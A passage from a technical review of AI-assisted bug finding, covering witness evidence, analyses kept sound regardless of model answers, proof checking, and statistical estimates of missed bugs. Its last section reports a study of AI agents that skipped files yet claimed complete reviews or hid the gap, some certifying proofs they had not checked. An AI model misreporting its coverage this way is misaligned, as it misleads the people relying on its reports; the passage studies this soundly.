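|---|---|---|
| the model judged the code to be buggy | 2,933 | 100% |
| a later stage examined the finding further | 2,125 | 72% |
| the reported problem produced a sign at runtime, such as a crash | 644 | 22% |
| a live demonstration worked | 224 | 8% |
| the finding met the strictest standard for exploitability | 62 | 2% |

Each level includes all the findings in the levels below it. The drop from runtime evidence to live demonstrations comes almost entirely from the operating system FreeBSD, where 459 findings produced runtime evidence but only 40 led to a live demonstration. In the other 13 projects, the numbers were 185 and 184.

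The 2,289 findings without runtime evidence consist of the 1,099 that BugStone-E2E rejected and 1,190 open cases:

- For 382, it had an argument that execution could reach the problem, but no runtime sign.
- It never ran tests for 808, of which 704 were in FreeBSD.

Treating all 2,289 as false alarms would therefore be a mistake. If all the runtime evidence is valid and all the rejections are correct, between 22% and 63% of the original findings are real security bugs, depending on how many of the open cases are real. More testing could narrow this range.

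Attempts to test a finding may be inconclusive because the program won't build, a necessary input is missing or the bug occurs only on certain hardware. Wu and colleagues therefore record "could not be tested" separately from "not exploitable".

### Bugs with no visible sign

A test can also run the faulty code without anyone noticing the bug. Memory errors often cause a crash or a report from a tool such as AddressSanitizer, but with command injection, path traversal and similar flaws, the program may seem to work normally. On the photo site, flow 5 could run an unwanted command and still produce a thumbnail. To detect the bug, a test would have to record which commands the server ran. A missing ownership check on photo deletion causes no error, because the site deletes the photo as requested. A test can detect this bug only if it specifies who is allowed to delete the photo.

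AnyPoC found a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine that slowed certain calculations without changing their results. For one kind of input, the optimised code always failed and the engine fell back to a slower method. A loop with that input took 165 milliseconds, compared with 5 for an ordinary input. The evidence was this difference in timing, which a test that checked only for crashes or wrong answers would have missed.

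The lack of runtime evidence is therefore hard to interpret for some kinds of bugs. BugStone-E2E examined 22 findings about deserialisation (rebuilding objects from stored data) in Google's Java library Guava, and none produced runtime evidence. They may all be false alarms, or the tests may have failed to create the right conditions or detect the bug's effects.

Even perfect evidence for every reported bug would not reveal the bugs that nobody reported. If B is the set of real bugs, R the set of reported ones, and W the set of findings with valid witnesses, then W ⊆ B ∩ R. Reporting only W makes the analysis complete but loses real bugs for which no test succeeded. Other people had reported 48 real bugs to the projects, and requiring a valid witness from AnyPoC would have kept only 24 or 26 of them, depending on the model.

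## Analyses that stay sound whatever the model answers

A required witness protects against false alarms. To protect against missed bugs, an analysis can keep the model outside what Wei and colleagues call the trusted base, the set of components whose mistakes could make the result wrong. The model can then affect only how precise or fast the analysis is.

Mitchell and Wang describe two ways to keep an analysis sound whatever the model answers. The analyser can give the model only choices that are all safe, so a bad answer makes the result less precise but not wrong. Or the model can propose something, such as a proof, and a conventional program checks it before anyone relies on it.

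### What merging values loses

The first approach builds on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An abstract interpreter covers all of a program's executions at once by calculating with descriptions of values instead of single values. A common description is an interval such as [100, 800], which stands for every number from 100 to 800.

Suppose the photo site sets a thumbnail's width to 100 for phones and 800 for other devices, and later divides by the width minus 400. The analyser follows both branches. Where they meet, it merges [100, 100] and [800, 800] into the smallest interval that contains both, [100, 800]. Subtracting 400 gives [−300, 400]. This interval includes 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because the program only ever divides by −300 or 400. The merged interval includes widths between 100 and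 800 that never occur.

Merging cannot hide a bug, however. Let γ(a) be the set of values that a description a stands for. An operation f on values and its counterpart f̂ on descriptions must satisfy

x ∈ γ(a) ⇒ f(x) ∈ γ(f̂(a))

so that every real result stays covered. Merging only enlarges the sets, so it never drops a real value.

The analyser could avoid the false alarm by following the two branches separately to the end. But 20 two-way splits in a row produce 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Practical analysers therefore merge branches only at some points. The analysis is sound whichever points are chosen, but choosing them well takes insight into the program, so it is a suitable job for a language model.

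Having the model calculate the intervals itself would be unsafe, because one wrong interval could exclude the value that triggers a bug. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) tested models on this task. They could follow the method when an algorithm guided them, but they still made errors.

### LLMAAM and the choice of addresses

Wei and colleagues' prototype, LLMAAM, has a model decide what to merge. It uses a framework from *Systematic Abstraction of Abstract Machines* (2011). In this framework, the analyser simulates a simplified computer that runs the program step by step and stores each variable's value at an address. A real execution uses a fresh address for every new variable, but the analyser has a finite set of addresses, so it sometimes has to reuse one. It then keeps the old values alongside the new one and has to consider all of them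 whenever it later reads that address.

The paper's example program calls an identity function, which returns whatever it receives, through a second function:

```
id(z)   = z
idid(w) = id(w)
x = idid(1)
y = idid(2)
return x
```

Each call to `idid` creates a new `w`, and the analyser needs an address for it:

| Addresses for `w` | Stored after the first call | Stored after the second call | Possible values of `w` in the second call |
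|---|---|---|---|
| one shared address, A | A: {1} | A: {1, 2} | 1 or 2 |
| two addresses, A and B | A: {1} | A: {1}, B: {2} | 2 |

The same choice arises for `z`. If either variable shares an address between the calls, the analyser concludes that `y` may be 1 or 2. If the program crashed whenever `y` was 2, the analyser would report the bug with any choice of addresses, because every choice keeps 2, the real value of `y`. If the program crashed only when `y` was 1, a shared address would cause a false alarm.

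The machine also stores the point where execution continues after each call. If both calls share an address for this, the second call can appear to return to the first call's place, as if the program had put 2 into `x`. A precise analysis must therefore keep both the arguments and the return points apart. (The prototype records 1 and 2 only as "some number", so in its results merging shows up as extra steps that the real program never takes.)

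At each of these choices, LLMAAM prompts the model with the current state of the analysis to decide which details an address should include, such as the surrounding variables or recent calls. Including more details can prevent values from being merged. The model's answers are mostly yes or no, and LLMAAM builds the address from them.

### Why any choice of addresses is sound

A standard soundness proof fixes in advance how real addresses correspond to the analyser's addresses. This doesn't work if a model picks addresses during the analysis, because nobody knows its choices beforehand. Might and Manolios solve the problem in *A posteriori soundness for non-deterministic abstract interpretations* by constructing the correspondence after the analysis finishes.

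In their example, a program reserves memory three times, and the real execution uses addresses 1, 2 and 3. If the analyser chose A, B and B for these allocations, the correspondence maps 1 to A and both 2 and 3 to B. If it chose A, B and A, the correspondence maps 3 to A instead. A suitable correspondence always exists because the real execution never uses the same address for two allocations, so no real address has to correspond to two choices. If the analyser's other rules are sound, every step of the real execution then matches a step in the analysis. The theorem holds even for random choices, so it also holds for choices made by a model that completely misunderstands the program.

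The set of addresses must be finite so that the analysis ends. If the analyser used a fresh address every time, it would retrace the real execution, which may run forever. *Automating Abstract Interpretation of Abstract Machines* (2015) places useful analyses between this extreme and one that is easy to compute but gives little information. A poor choice of addresses can also make a finite analysis too slow to complete. A tool that runs out of time must report that it has no result, because treating the program as safe would make the tool unsound.

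Wei and colleagues tested LLMAAM with the small and now old model GPT-4o-mini on four tiny programs. They compared it with six fixed strategies for choosing addresses. All the results are over-approximations, so a smaller number of states generally means fewer impossible executions:

| Program | Best fixed strategy | Worst fixed strategy | LLMAAM, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| idid (the example above) | 33 | 42 | 33, 33, 33 |
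| kcfa2 | 203 | no result within 10 minutes | 133, 153, 272 |
| mj09 | 179 | 6,849 | 199, 268, 281 |
| loop2 | 108 | 149 | 108, 108, 108 |

The paper reports that LLMAAM outperformed the other strategies on three of the four programs. By these figures, it tied with the best of them on two and beat them on one, in two runs out of three. A single fixed strategy also came within two states of the best fixed result on every program, so the evidence that a model chooses better is weak. But the variation between runs does not affect soundness here. The three runs on kcfa2 differ in size by a factor of two, and all three are sound.

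The evaluation did not include realistic programs, and LLMAAM handles only a small research language. Wei and colleagues suggest other choices a model could make without risking soundness, such as which paths to follow separately (as in the thumbnail example) and which variables to track together.

Having a model write the analyser's own rules is riskier. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explores this for programs that analyse neural networks. A rule must be sound for every possible description, and there are infinitely many, so tests cannot establish its soundness. The rule needs a proof, which requires the second approach.

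### Loop invariants that a verifier checks

Loops make a program much harder to prove correct because they can run any number of times. A proof usually relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass. Finding a good one is hard, and no algorithm always succeeds, but checking one is much easier.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give an example in which a variable `x` must never equal 700 at the end. A simple loop of this kind starts with `x` at 3 and adds 7 in each pass. Let P be what holds before the loop, B the condition for another pass, S the code in the loop and Q the claim to prove. An invariant I must meet three conditions:

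- P ⇒ I, so I holds at the start;
- {I ∧ B} S {I}, so if I holds before a pass, it holds after it;
- I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q, so I implies the claim once the loop ends.

A model might propose any of these candidates:

| Candidate | Holds at the start? | Survives every pass? | Proves `x` ≠ 700? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` < 700 | yes | no, 696 becomes 703 | yes |
| `x` > 0 | yes | yes | no |
| `x` leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 | yes | yes | yes, because 700 leaves remainder 0 |

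Only the last candidate proves the claim. The first is wrong, and the second is true but too weak to help.

Quokka uses UAutomizer, a conventional verifier, to check whether the candidate holds in every execution and whether the claim holds if the candidate is assumed. Quokka accepts the claim only if UAutomizer proves both. The first proof is essential because a false assumption can make almost anything provable. If UAutomizer finds that the claim fails even under the assumption, Quokka rejects the claim whether or not the candidate is true, because an assumption can only rule out executions. Quokka treats every other outcome as inconclusive.

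UAutomizer verified the invariants that GPT-5.2 proposed for 710 of 866 programs, but it can prove many of these programs without the model's help. With a limit of 60 seconds, the model helped it solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, the model helped with only one. The researchers examined 50 attempts that had timed out. In 19, the model had repeated the claim as its invariant, and only seven invariants were wrong. Quokka also solved 24 programs from a separate set that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes.

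This approach doesn't require a leading commercial model. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, ran open models on a single local machine and used the verifier ESBMC to check every candidate invariant. Their best configuration solved 431 of 499 problems (86%). In 75 cases, a conventional search found the invariant without calling a model. When the system ran out of attempts, it reported "unknown".

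### Checking the right claim about the right program

A verifier's approval is worthless if the model has changed the question. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, had to guard against this in RAINFALL, a system that proves that loops end. Their example repeats two steps for as long as `x` is greater than 0:

```
x = x - y
y = y + 1
```

If `y` starts negative, `x` grows at first, so it isn't obvious that the loop ends. The proof uses a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Here it needs two phases. First −`y` falls until `y` is positive, and then `x` falls until the loop stops.

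The model adds this argument to the program as assertions, statements that must hold whenever execution reaches them. The paper shows three faulty attempts and the check that catches each:

| What the model wrote | Why it fails | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `x - 1` in place of `x - y` | the proof is about a different program | a comparison with the original code |
| the right quantities, but no assertion that `x` falls in the second phase | the assertions also hold for a loop that never ends | a comparison with the required form |
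| `x - 2` as the second quantity | with `x` and `y` both at 1, both quantities are already negative while the loop is still running | UAutomizer |

On 170 programs, these checks caught 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively, so most of those caught were incomplete code or assertions. RAINFALL can detect such omissions because the required parts have a fixed form. No comparable check exists for the photo site's sinks.

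With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate. PROTON 2.1, the winner of the 2026 competition for such tools, proved termination for 311, and the two tools together covered 346. Each program contains a single loop and comes from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data.

Models can also write much larger proofs. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested a coding agent with Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a logic for proving properties of programs that share memory between parallel tasks. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. The proof assistant Coq checks such proofs and rejects wrong steps, so a mistake means the agent has to try again but does not produce a false theorem.

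### Claims that a checker cannot settle

A checker needs a precise statement in which every term is defined. "`x` leaves remainder 3 at the start of every pass" meets this requirement, because the programming language defines what each step does to `x`. The requirement rules out "these four inputs are all the photo site's sources", because a source is an input of untrusted data, and whether data is untrusted depends on who can control it. For example, the code may read a settings file without showing whether an attacker can edit that file.

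Many questions in a security review fall between these two:

| Claim | Can a checker settle it? |
|---|---|
| this array index always stays in range | yes, given a strong enough invariant |
| these are all the direct calls to `os.system` | yes, by parsing the code |
| `clean_name` makes a file name safe for a command line | only after someone specifies which characters are dangerous |
| these are all the sources of untrusted data | only after someone defines who may be an attacker and what they control |
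| this outside library is safe to use | usually not, if its code is unavailable |

Mitchell and Wang give further examples of questions that are hard to check formally, such as whether a newly published vulnerability affects the installed version of a library, or whether a call respects an undocumented convention. Some of the evidence needed to answer them is outside the program.

A designer can sometimes make an incomplete list less dangerous by having the model list what is safe instead of what is unsafe. Suppose the analyser treats every input to the photo site as untrusted unless the model lists it as safe. An omission then causes a false alarm instead of a missed bug. A wrong entry can still hide a bug, so the analysis is not sound, but a reviewer can check each entry without having to search for missing ones.

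Some designs, such as EVIDENT by Li and colleagues, check only part of what soundness requires. EVIDENT's harness may not be faithful to the kernel.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the programming language, which may differ from the language as it runs. The invariant in the loop example assumes that `x` can grow without limit. If `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer in C, it wraps around to 0 after 4,294,967,295, which changes its remainder when divided by 7. After 3,681,400,639 passes, `x` is exactly 700. A verifier that treats integers as unlimited would accept the invariant and miss this bug, while one that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the invariant. RAINFALL's proofs ignore such overflow, and Pirzada and colleagues excluded 21 problems in which it was unavoidable.

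Real analysers also make exceptions for features such as reflection, which lets a program choose at run time which code to call. Keeping the model outside the trusted base does not remove these exceptions, so a *soundy* analyser that uses a model is still only soundy. Concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time, is also difficult. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 projects for agents that write verified software, largely leaves out concurrent protocols because they were hard to translate into Lean, the proof language it uses. Kan's results with Iris show that proofs about concurrent code are possible, but someone has to build the logic for them first.

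Proofs about programs often rely on assumptions about library code. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attached formal specifications and proofs to 500 real programming tasks. Proving every existing function that the new code calls would have been infeasible, so they wrote down what each one was supposed to do and tested these statements on many inputs. If the tests missed an error in a statement, a proof that relies on it may reach a false conclusion.

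The proof also covers only the properties in the specification. One of the 500 tasks concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a graph. The specification requires every point to lie within the plot's bounds and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second requirement, bounds that were far too large would also satisfy the specification.

Models often write partial specifications of this kind. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, the share of tasks it solved rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. The usual fault was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour, so a verified program could still be wrong. The paper reports that 56% of these specifications passed an audit, but it also gives failure rates of 51% for solved tasks and 92% for unsolved ones. Those rates would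 put the pass rate below half, so the figures either cover different samples or contain an error. Either way, a large share of the specifications were faulty. Using a proof checker therefore does not remove the problem of omissions, because a specification is also a list of requirements, and the checker cannot detect a missing one.

Bugs can also occur just outside the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent tested the program with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, where a damaged archive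 could make the program run out of memory. The other was a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program.

Finally, the checker must be correct. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports a flaw in the core of Lean that let it accept proofs of false statements. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a separate case in which compiled code behaved differently from its logical definition, so a false proof looked valid. Lean's developers have fixed both. Abstract interpreters can have such bugs too, which is why *Verified Functional Programming of an Abstract Interpreter* (Franceschino, Pichardie and Talpin) presents one with a formal proof of its soundness.

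## Estimating how many bugs were missed

Reviewers can measure an analysis's precision by checking each bug it reports. Recall, |B ∩ R| / |B|, also requires the number of real bugs, |B|, and nobody knows that number for real software. The photo site is an exception only because its table of flows lists all four bugs. A 2026 survey of AI vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, therefore grades systems by precision. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured recall on known vulnerabilities, but on current projects it counted only warnings and false alarms.

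Most published recall figures replace B with a set K of bugs that somebody already knows:

measured recall = |K ∩ R| / |K|

This equals the true recall only if the analysis finds the bugs in K as often as it finds the others. Statistical methods instead estimate |B| from the overlap between several reports. All of these substitutes have biases:

| Substitute for the full list of bugs | Main weakness | Likely error in recall |
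|---|---|---|
| planted flaws | they differ from the mistakes programmers make | either direction |
| known past vulnerabilities | the model may have read about them in training | too high |
| an old version, with flaws disclosed since | bugs that nobody has found or disclosed are missing | probably too high |
| another tool's output | it contains that tool's own misses and false alarms | either direction |
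| overlap between reports | bugs that are hard to find barely affect the overlap | too high, unless false alarms outweigh this |

### Lists of known bugs

Planting bugs in a program gives researchers a known total, but that total leaves out any bugs the program already had. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, autonomous systems searched open-source projects for bugs that the organisers had added. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* notes that the systems found most of these, plus 18 that nobody had planted.

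When a model plants the bugs, as in the study by Pushkar and colleagues, even the total number of bugs is uncertain. The same model later reported only 15% of the flaws in C files that were supposed to contain nine.

Researchers can put real flaws back into a document instead of inventing new ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments on requirements documents. Each document contained between 15 and 29 mistakes that people had made while writing it or had discovered later in development. These did not include mistakes that nobody had noticed.

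Published vulnerabilities are real too, but their descriptions and fixes are on the web, so a model may reproduce them from its training data instead of finding them by analyzing the code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* reduced this risk by scanning software whose vulnerabilities were not yet public, although the code was public.

Scoring against published vulnerabilities also doesn't credit other real bugs. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* counts every finding that matches no known vulnerability as a false alarm, so its false alarm figures are upper limits. It calls its recall a lower limit because a match counts only if a person confirms it. This check protects against wrong matches, but recall on bugs that nobody has found could still be lower than the reported figure.

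Another tool's output is a convenient list to compare against because it exists for any program. Tal and colleagues found that their five Claude configurations reported between 68% and 81% of the vulnerabilities on Snyk Code's list. These are rates of agreement with Snyk Code, and they warn that treating its list as the truth would be circular. A bug that both Snyk Code and the model miss doesn't affect either tool's score.

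Pooling confirmed bugs from many tools gives a more complete list, but still not a full one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the two runs of the most successful model found 60.4% of the bugs in the pool. Of all the bugs in the pool, 14.3% were found by only one model, so the pool would have been smaller with fewer models.

### Rolling wolfSSL back

Security announcements reveal some of the flaws in older versions of a program, so researchers can run a tool on an old version and check how many of those flaws it finds. Wu and colleagues did this to compare BugStone-E2E with three other systems on version 5.8.4 of the encryption library wolfSSL. The release notes for the next three versions listed 68 vulnerabilities, and the researchers could locate 64 of them in the old code. They counted a flaw as found if a system reported the function that the fix later changed.

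| System | Model | Flaws found, of 64 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 | 52% |
| Codex security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 34% |
| Anthropic's reference scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 23% |
| Visa's scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5% |

A second scan, using the model Kimi-K2.5, brought BugStone-E2E's total to 35 flaws. The other three systems found eight that it had missed, so the four systems together found 43 of the flaws and missed the remaining 21.

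The original list had only nine flaws, all from Anthropic's own disclosure programme. Anthropic's and Visa's scaffolds found none of them, so both looked worse than they did on the longer list. A system with a recall of 23% would find none of nine typical flaws about 9% of the time. Even with 64 flaws, BugStone-E2E's recall of 52% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from chance alone.

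The ranking also calls for caution because Wu and colleagues built the winning system and tested only one program. Their scoring rule gives credit to a report that names the right function for the wrong reason, which favours systems that report more places. BugStone-E2E's two scans reported 103 and 70 places, compared with 52 for Codex and at most 26 for each of the others. However, the automatic scoring agreed with human judgement in 59 of 63 decisions, and two of the four errors favoured a competitor.

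BugStone-E2E's rules come from vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026. The paper doesn't mention excluding wolfSSL's own later fixes, so some rules may come from flaws that are also in the answer key.

The count of 21 flaws that every system missed is firmer evidence than the ranking, because generous scoring can only lower it. Together, the four systems missed about a third of the known flaws, despite their different designs and models.

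### Estimating a total from two samples

Biologists also need totals they cannot count directly, and they often use a method called capture-recapture. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later, a second catch of 62 frogs includes six with marks. If marked frogs are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, then 6/62 = 41/N, where N is the number of frogs. In general, with n₁ and n₂ animals in the two catches and m in both,

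N = n₁n₂ / m

This gives about 424 frogs. Geer recommends a version that works better for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 377.

In software, bugs replace the frogs, and each catch is one reviewer's or one tool's report. Takamatsu and colleagues trace this use to 1992 work by Eick and others, which applied the method to 13 design reviews. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those designs, so the estimates couldn't be checked. Geer proposed estimating the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities by having at least three independent teams test the same program.

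The simple formula assumes that:

- the code doesn't change between samples;
- every bug is equally likely to be found;
- finding a bug in one sample doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the other;
- people correctly recognise when two reports describe the same bug;
- every reported bug is real.

Bug-finding clearly violates the second assumption. Easy bugs tend to appear in both reports, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too small. Three earlier results show the effect, because in each case other scans or later disclosures provide a minimum for the total:

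| Two samples | Estimated total | Number already known |
|---|---|---|
| two average Pillow scans, with 134 places each and 102 in common | 176 places | 243 |
| two GLM-5.3 runs, with 127 and 115 confirmed bugs and 82 in common | 178 bugs | 265 |
| BugStone-E2E's scans of wolfSSL, and those of the other three systems | 44 to 55 flaws | 64 |

The wolfSSL estimate is a range because the three other systems together found between 22 and 40 flaws, eight of which were not among the 35 that BugStone-E2E found. All three estimates are too low. Based on the GLM-5.3 estimate, the first run's recall would be 71%, but it was at most 48%.

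Samples that fail for different reasons can give much better estimates. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. In the main experiment, the programs that forwarded two of the logs failed at the same time. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the state the agents left the system in raised this to 269. For bug-finding, the result suggests pairing a model's scan with a method such as fuzzing rather than another scan by the same model.

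Geer also describes a method for cases where people remove what they catch, as developers do when they fix bugs. If a first search finds 78 frogs and a second search with equal effort finds 57 of the remaining ones, the original number was about 78² / (78 − 57), or 290. This calculation requires each search to catch the same fraction of what is left, so it fails when tools improve between searches. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. That increase may reflect more effective searching and is little help in estimating how many remain.

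### The Chao2 estimator

With more than two scans, researchers can use how often each place appears to estimate how many bugs were missed. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains the idea for species. Almost all the information about undetected species comes from the rare species that were detected, because any sample would contain the common ones.

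The Chao2 estimator uses the places that appear in exactly one or two scans:

Ŝ = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here m is the number of scans, S is the number of distinct places reported across all scans, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of places reported by exactly one scan and exactly two. The second term estimates Q₀, the number of places that no scan has reported. Biologists use the same formula. *Profiling of the TCRβ repertoire in non-model species using high-throughput sequencing* uses it to estimate the variety of immune-cell receptors in an animal from four repeated measurements.

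The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose each scan reports place i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other scans. The expected counts are then

- E(Q₀) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ
- E(Q₁) = m Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ⁻¹
- E(Q₂) = (m(m − 1) / 2) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ⁻²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, the first sum times the third is at least the square of the second. Rearranging gives

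E(Q₀) ≥ ((m − 1) / m) × E(Q₁)² / (2E(Q₂))

The two sides are equal if every place has the same probability. If the probabilities differ, the formula generally gives too small a number, so *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes the result as a lower bound.

For the ten Pillow scans, m = 10, S = 243 and Q₁ = 55. Wu and colleagues report an estimate of about 302 places, of which the ten scans had covered 80.4%. They do not give Q₂, but only 23 fits both figures:

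243 + 0.9 × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 302

So about 59 places remained unreported, and finding them would take many more scans. Fifty-five places appeared in only one of the ten scans. Each would have been new if that scan had come last, so a tenth scan added 5.5 new places on average. At $161 per scan, each new place cost about $29, before anyone checked whether it was a real bug.

The formula divides by zero if no place appears exactly twice. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives a corrected form of a closely related estimator, replacing Q₁² / (2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1) / (2(Q₂ + 1)). The same correction would lower the Pillow estimate to about 299.

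### Why false alarms count as species

The figure of 302 is an estimate of how many places in Pillow this set-up would report if it ran often enough. Wu and colleagues stress that it is not the number of vulnerabilities. The formula treats every distinct finding as a species, whether or not the bug is real.

False alarms that appear only once have an especially large effect on the estimate because the formula squares Q₁. The real number of false alarms is unknown, but if 20 of the 55 places that appeared once were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimated number of unreported places from 59 to 24, and the estimated total from 302 to 247.

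The findings outside Snyk Code's list show the same problem. Of those 161 findings, 80 appeared in one run out of five and 24 in two. Chao2 would predict about 107 more, even though the 161 include known false alarms. Some may also be duplicates with slightly different line numbers, and each duplicate adds an extra species to the count, just as a false alarm does.

Ecologists call such items ghosts. When they identify animals from genetic samples, a laboratory error can create an animal that doesn't exist and that nobody will ever catch again. Takamatsu and colleagues work out the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose one list contains exactly the C real items, and the other contains T items, of which M are real. The two-sample estimate is then

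CT / M = C / precision

so an imperfect second list always inflates the estimate, however many real items it contains. They compared two text searches with an exact index of which definitions a large computer-checked proof uses. The search with a precision of 81.8% produced an estimate 1.22 times the true total, and the one with a precision of 87.4% produced 1.14 times.

A false alarm that appears in every scan adds one to S but nothing to Q₁ or Q₂, so it doesn't change the estimated number of unreported places. Confirming findings before counting them removes both kinds of false alarm, but it can also remove real bugs for which no test succeeded. Confirmation doesn't remove the bias from bugs of unequal difficulty. In the two GLM-5.3 runs, all the bugs were confirmed and the estimate was still far too low.

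The estimates also don't show when an assumption has failed. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the system's final state. The share of 95% intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Theodoro concludes that users have to check the assumptions by examining how they collected the samples.

### Flaws that never reached the model

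The 21 vulnerabilities in the old version of Pillow that became public later provide a check on recall that doesn't depend on the overlap between scans:

| Stage | Flaws remaining | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| present in the code | 21 | 100% |
| on BugStone-E2E's list of candidates | 7 | 33% |
| passed to the model after filtering | 5 | 24% |
| reported in at least one of ten scans | 4 | 19% |
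| reported in a typical scan | 1 | 5% |

According to the Chao2 estimate, the ten scans had covered about 80% of the places they could report, yet they found only 19% of these flaws. The 95% interval for recall is wide because there are so few flaws, running from about 5% to 42%, but even its upper end is far below 80%.

The two percentages measure different things. The recall of the ten scans combined is the share of flaws that reached the model times the share of those that it reported at least once:

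5/21 × 4/5 = 4/21

The overlap between scans provides information only about the second factor. A flaw that never reaches the model appears in no scan, so it leaves S, Q₁ and Q₂ unchanged. Theodoro found a similar failure when agents used a tool whose individual actions were not logged. Only 76% of the 95% intervals contained the true number, though the results looked normal.

Repeating the scan can therefore recover only flaws that the model examined and wrongly dismissed. BugStone-E2E would need more or broader rules and a looser filter to find the other 16.

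## What a reader can conclude from a report, or from an empty one

The reader of a bug report usually has no estimate of how many bugs the model missed. What they can conclude depends on how much of the code the model read, and often the only account of that is the model's own. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether such accounts are true.

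### Whether agents describe their work accurately

Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three are code reviews: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent checks a collection of mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from a long backlog. Each task has 100 to 519 files, and the researchers planted one to four defects among them. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest task would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, and each of the other tasks would fill 27% or less. A lack of space therefore can't explain why these models skipped files.

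The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The commercial models worked in their makers' own coding tools and the four open models in Claude Code. In the prompt, the researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the record of every run and counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model.

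| What the agent did | Runs, of 1,140 | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| opened every file | 366 (32%) | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| skipped files and said so | 152 (13%) | 367 of 478 (77%) |
| skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and they hid or denied the gap in 80.4% of those runs. The rate of hiding or denying it ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families did no better than the others. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

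Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. This ratio pools all five tasks, so it may partly reflect which tasks led to false claims. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. It is more direct to compare agents by what they had read. They reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read every line needed to recognise it, and 2% of the time otherwise.

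In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of the 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered but didn't mention the 25 files it hadn't opened. It also missed two of the four planted defects, download links that never expired and a log that kept users' password-reset links, even though it had read all four faulty files in full. An honest statement of coverage would have disclosed the unopened files, but it would not have revealed either defect.

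A model can also open a file without reading much of it. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the model read less than half of the lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

### Subagents and objections

Some coding tools let an agent hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further agents that report back to it. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest:

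| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 87% | 97% |
| Average share of lines read | 67% | 87% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Runs with unopened files, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of those runs that hid or denied the gap | 81% | 94% |

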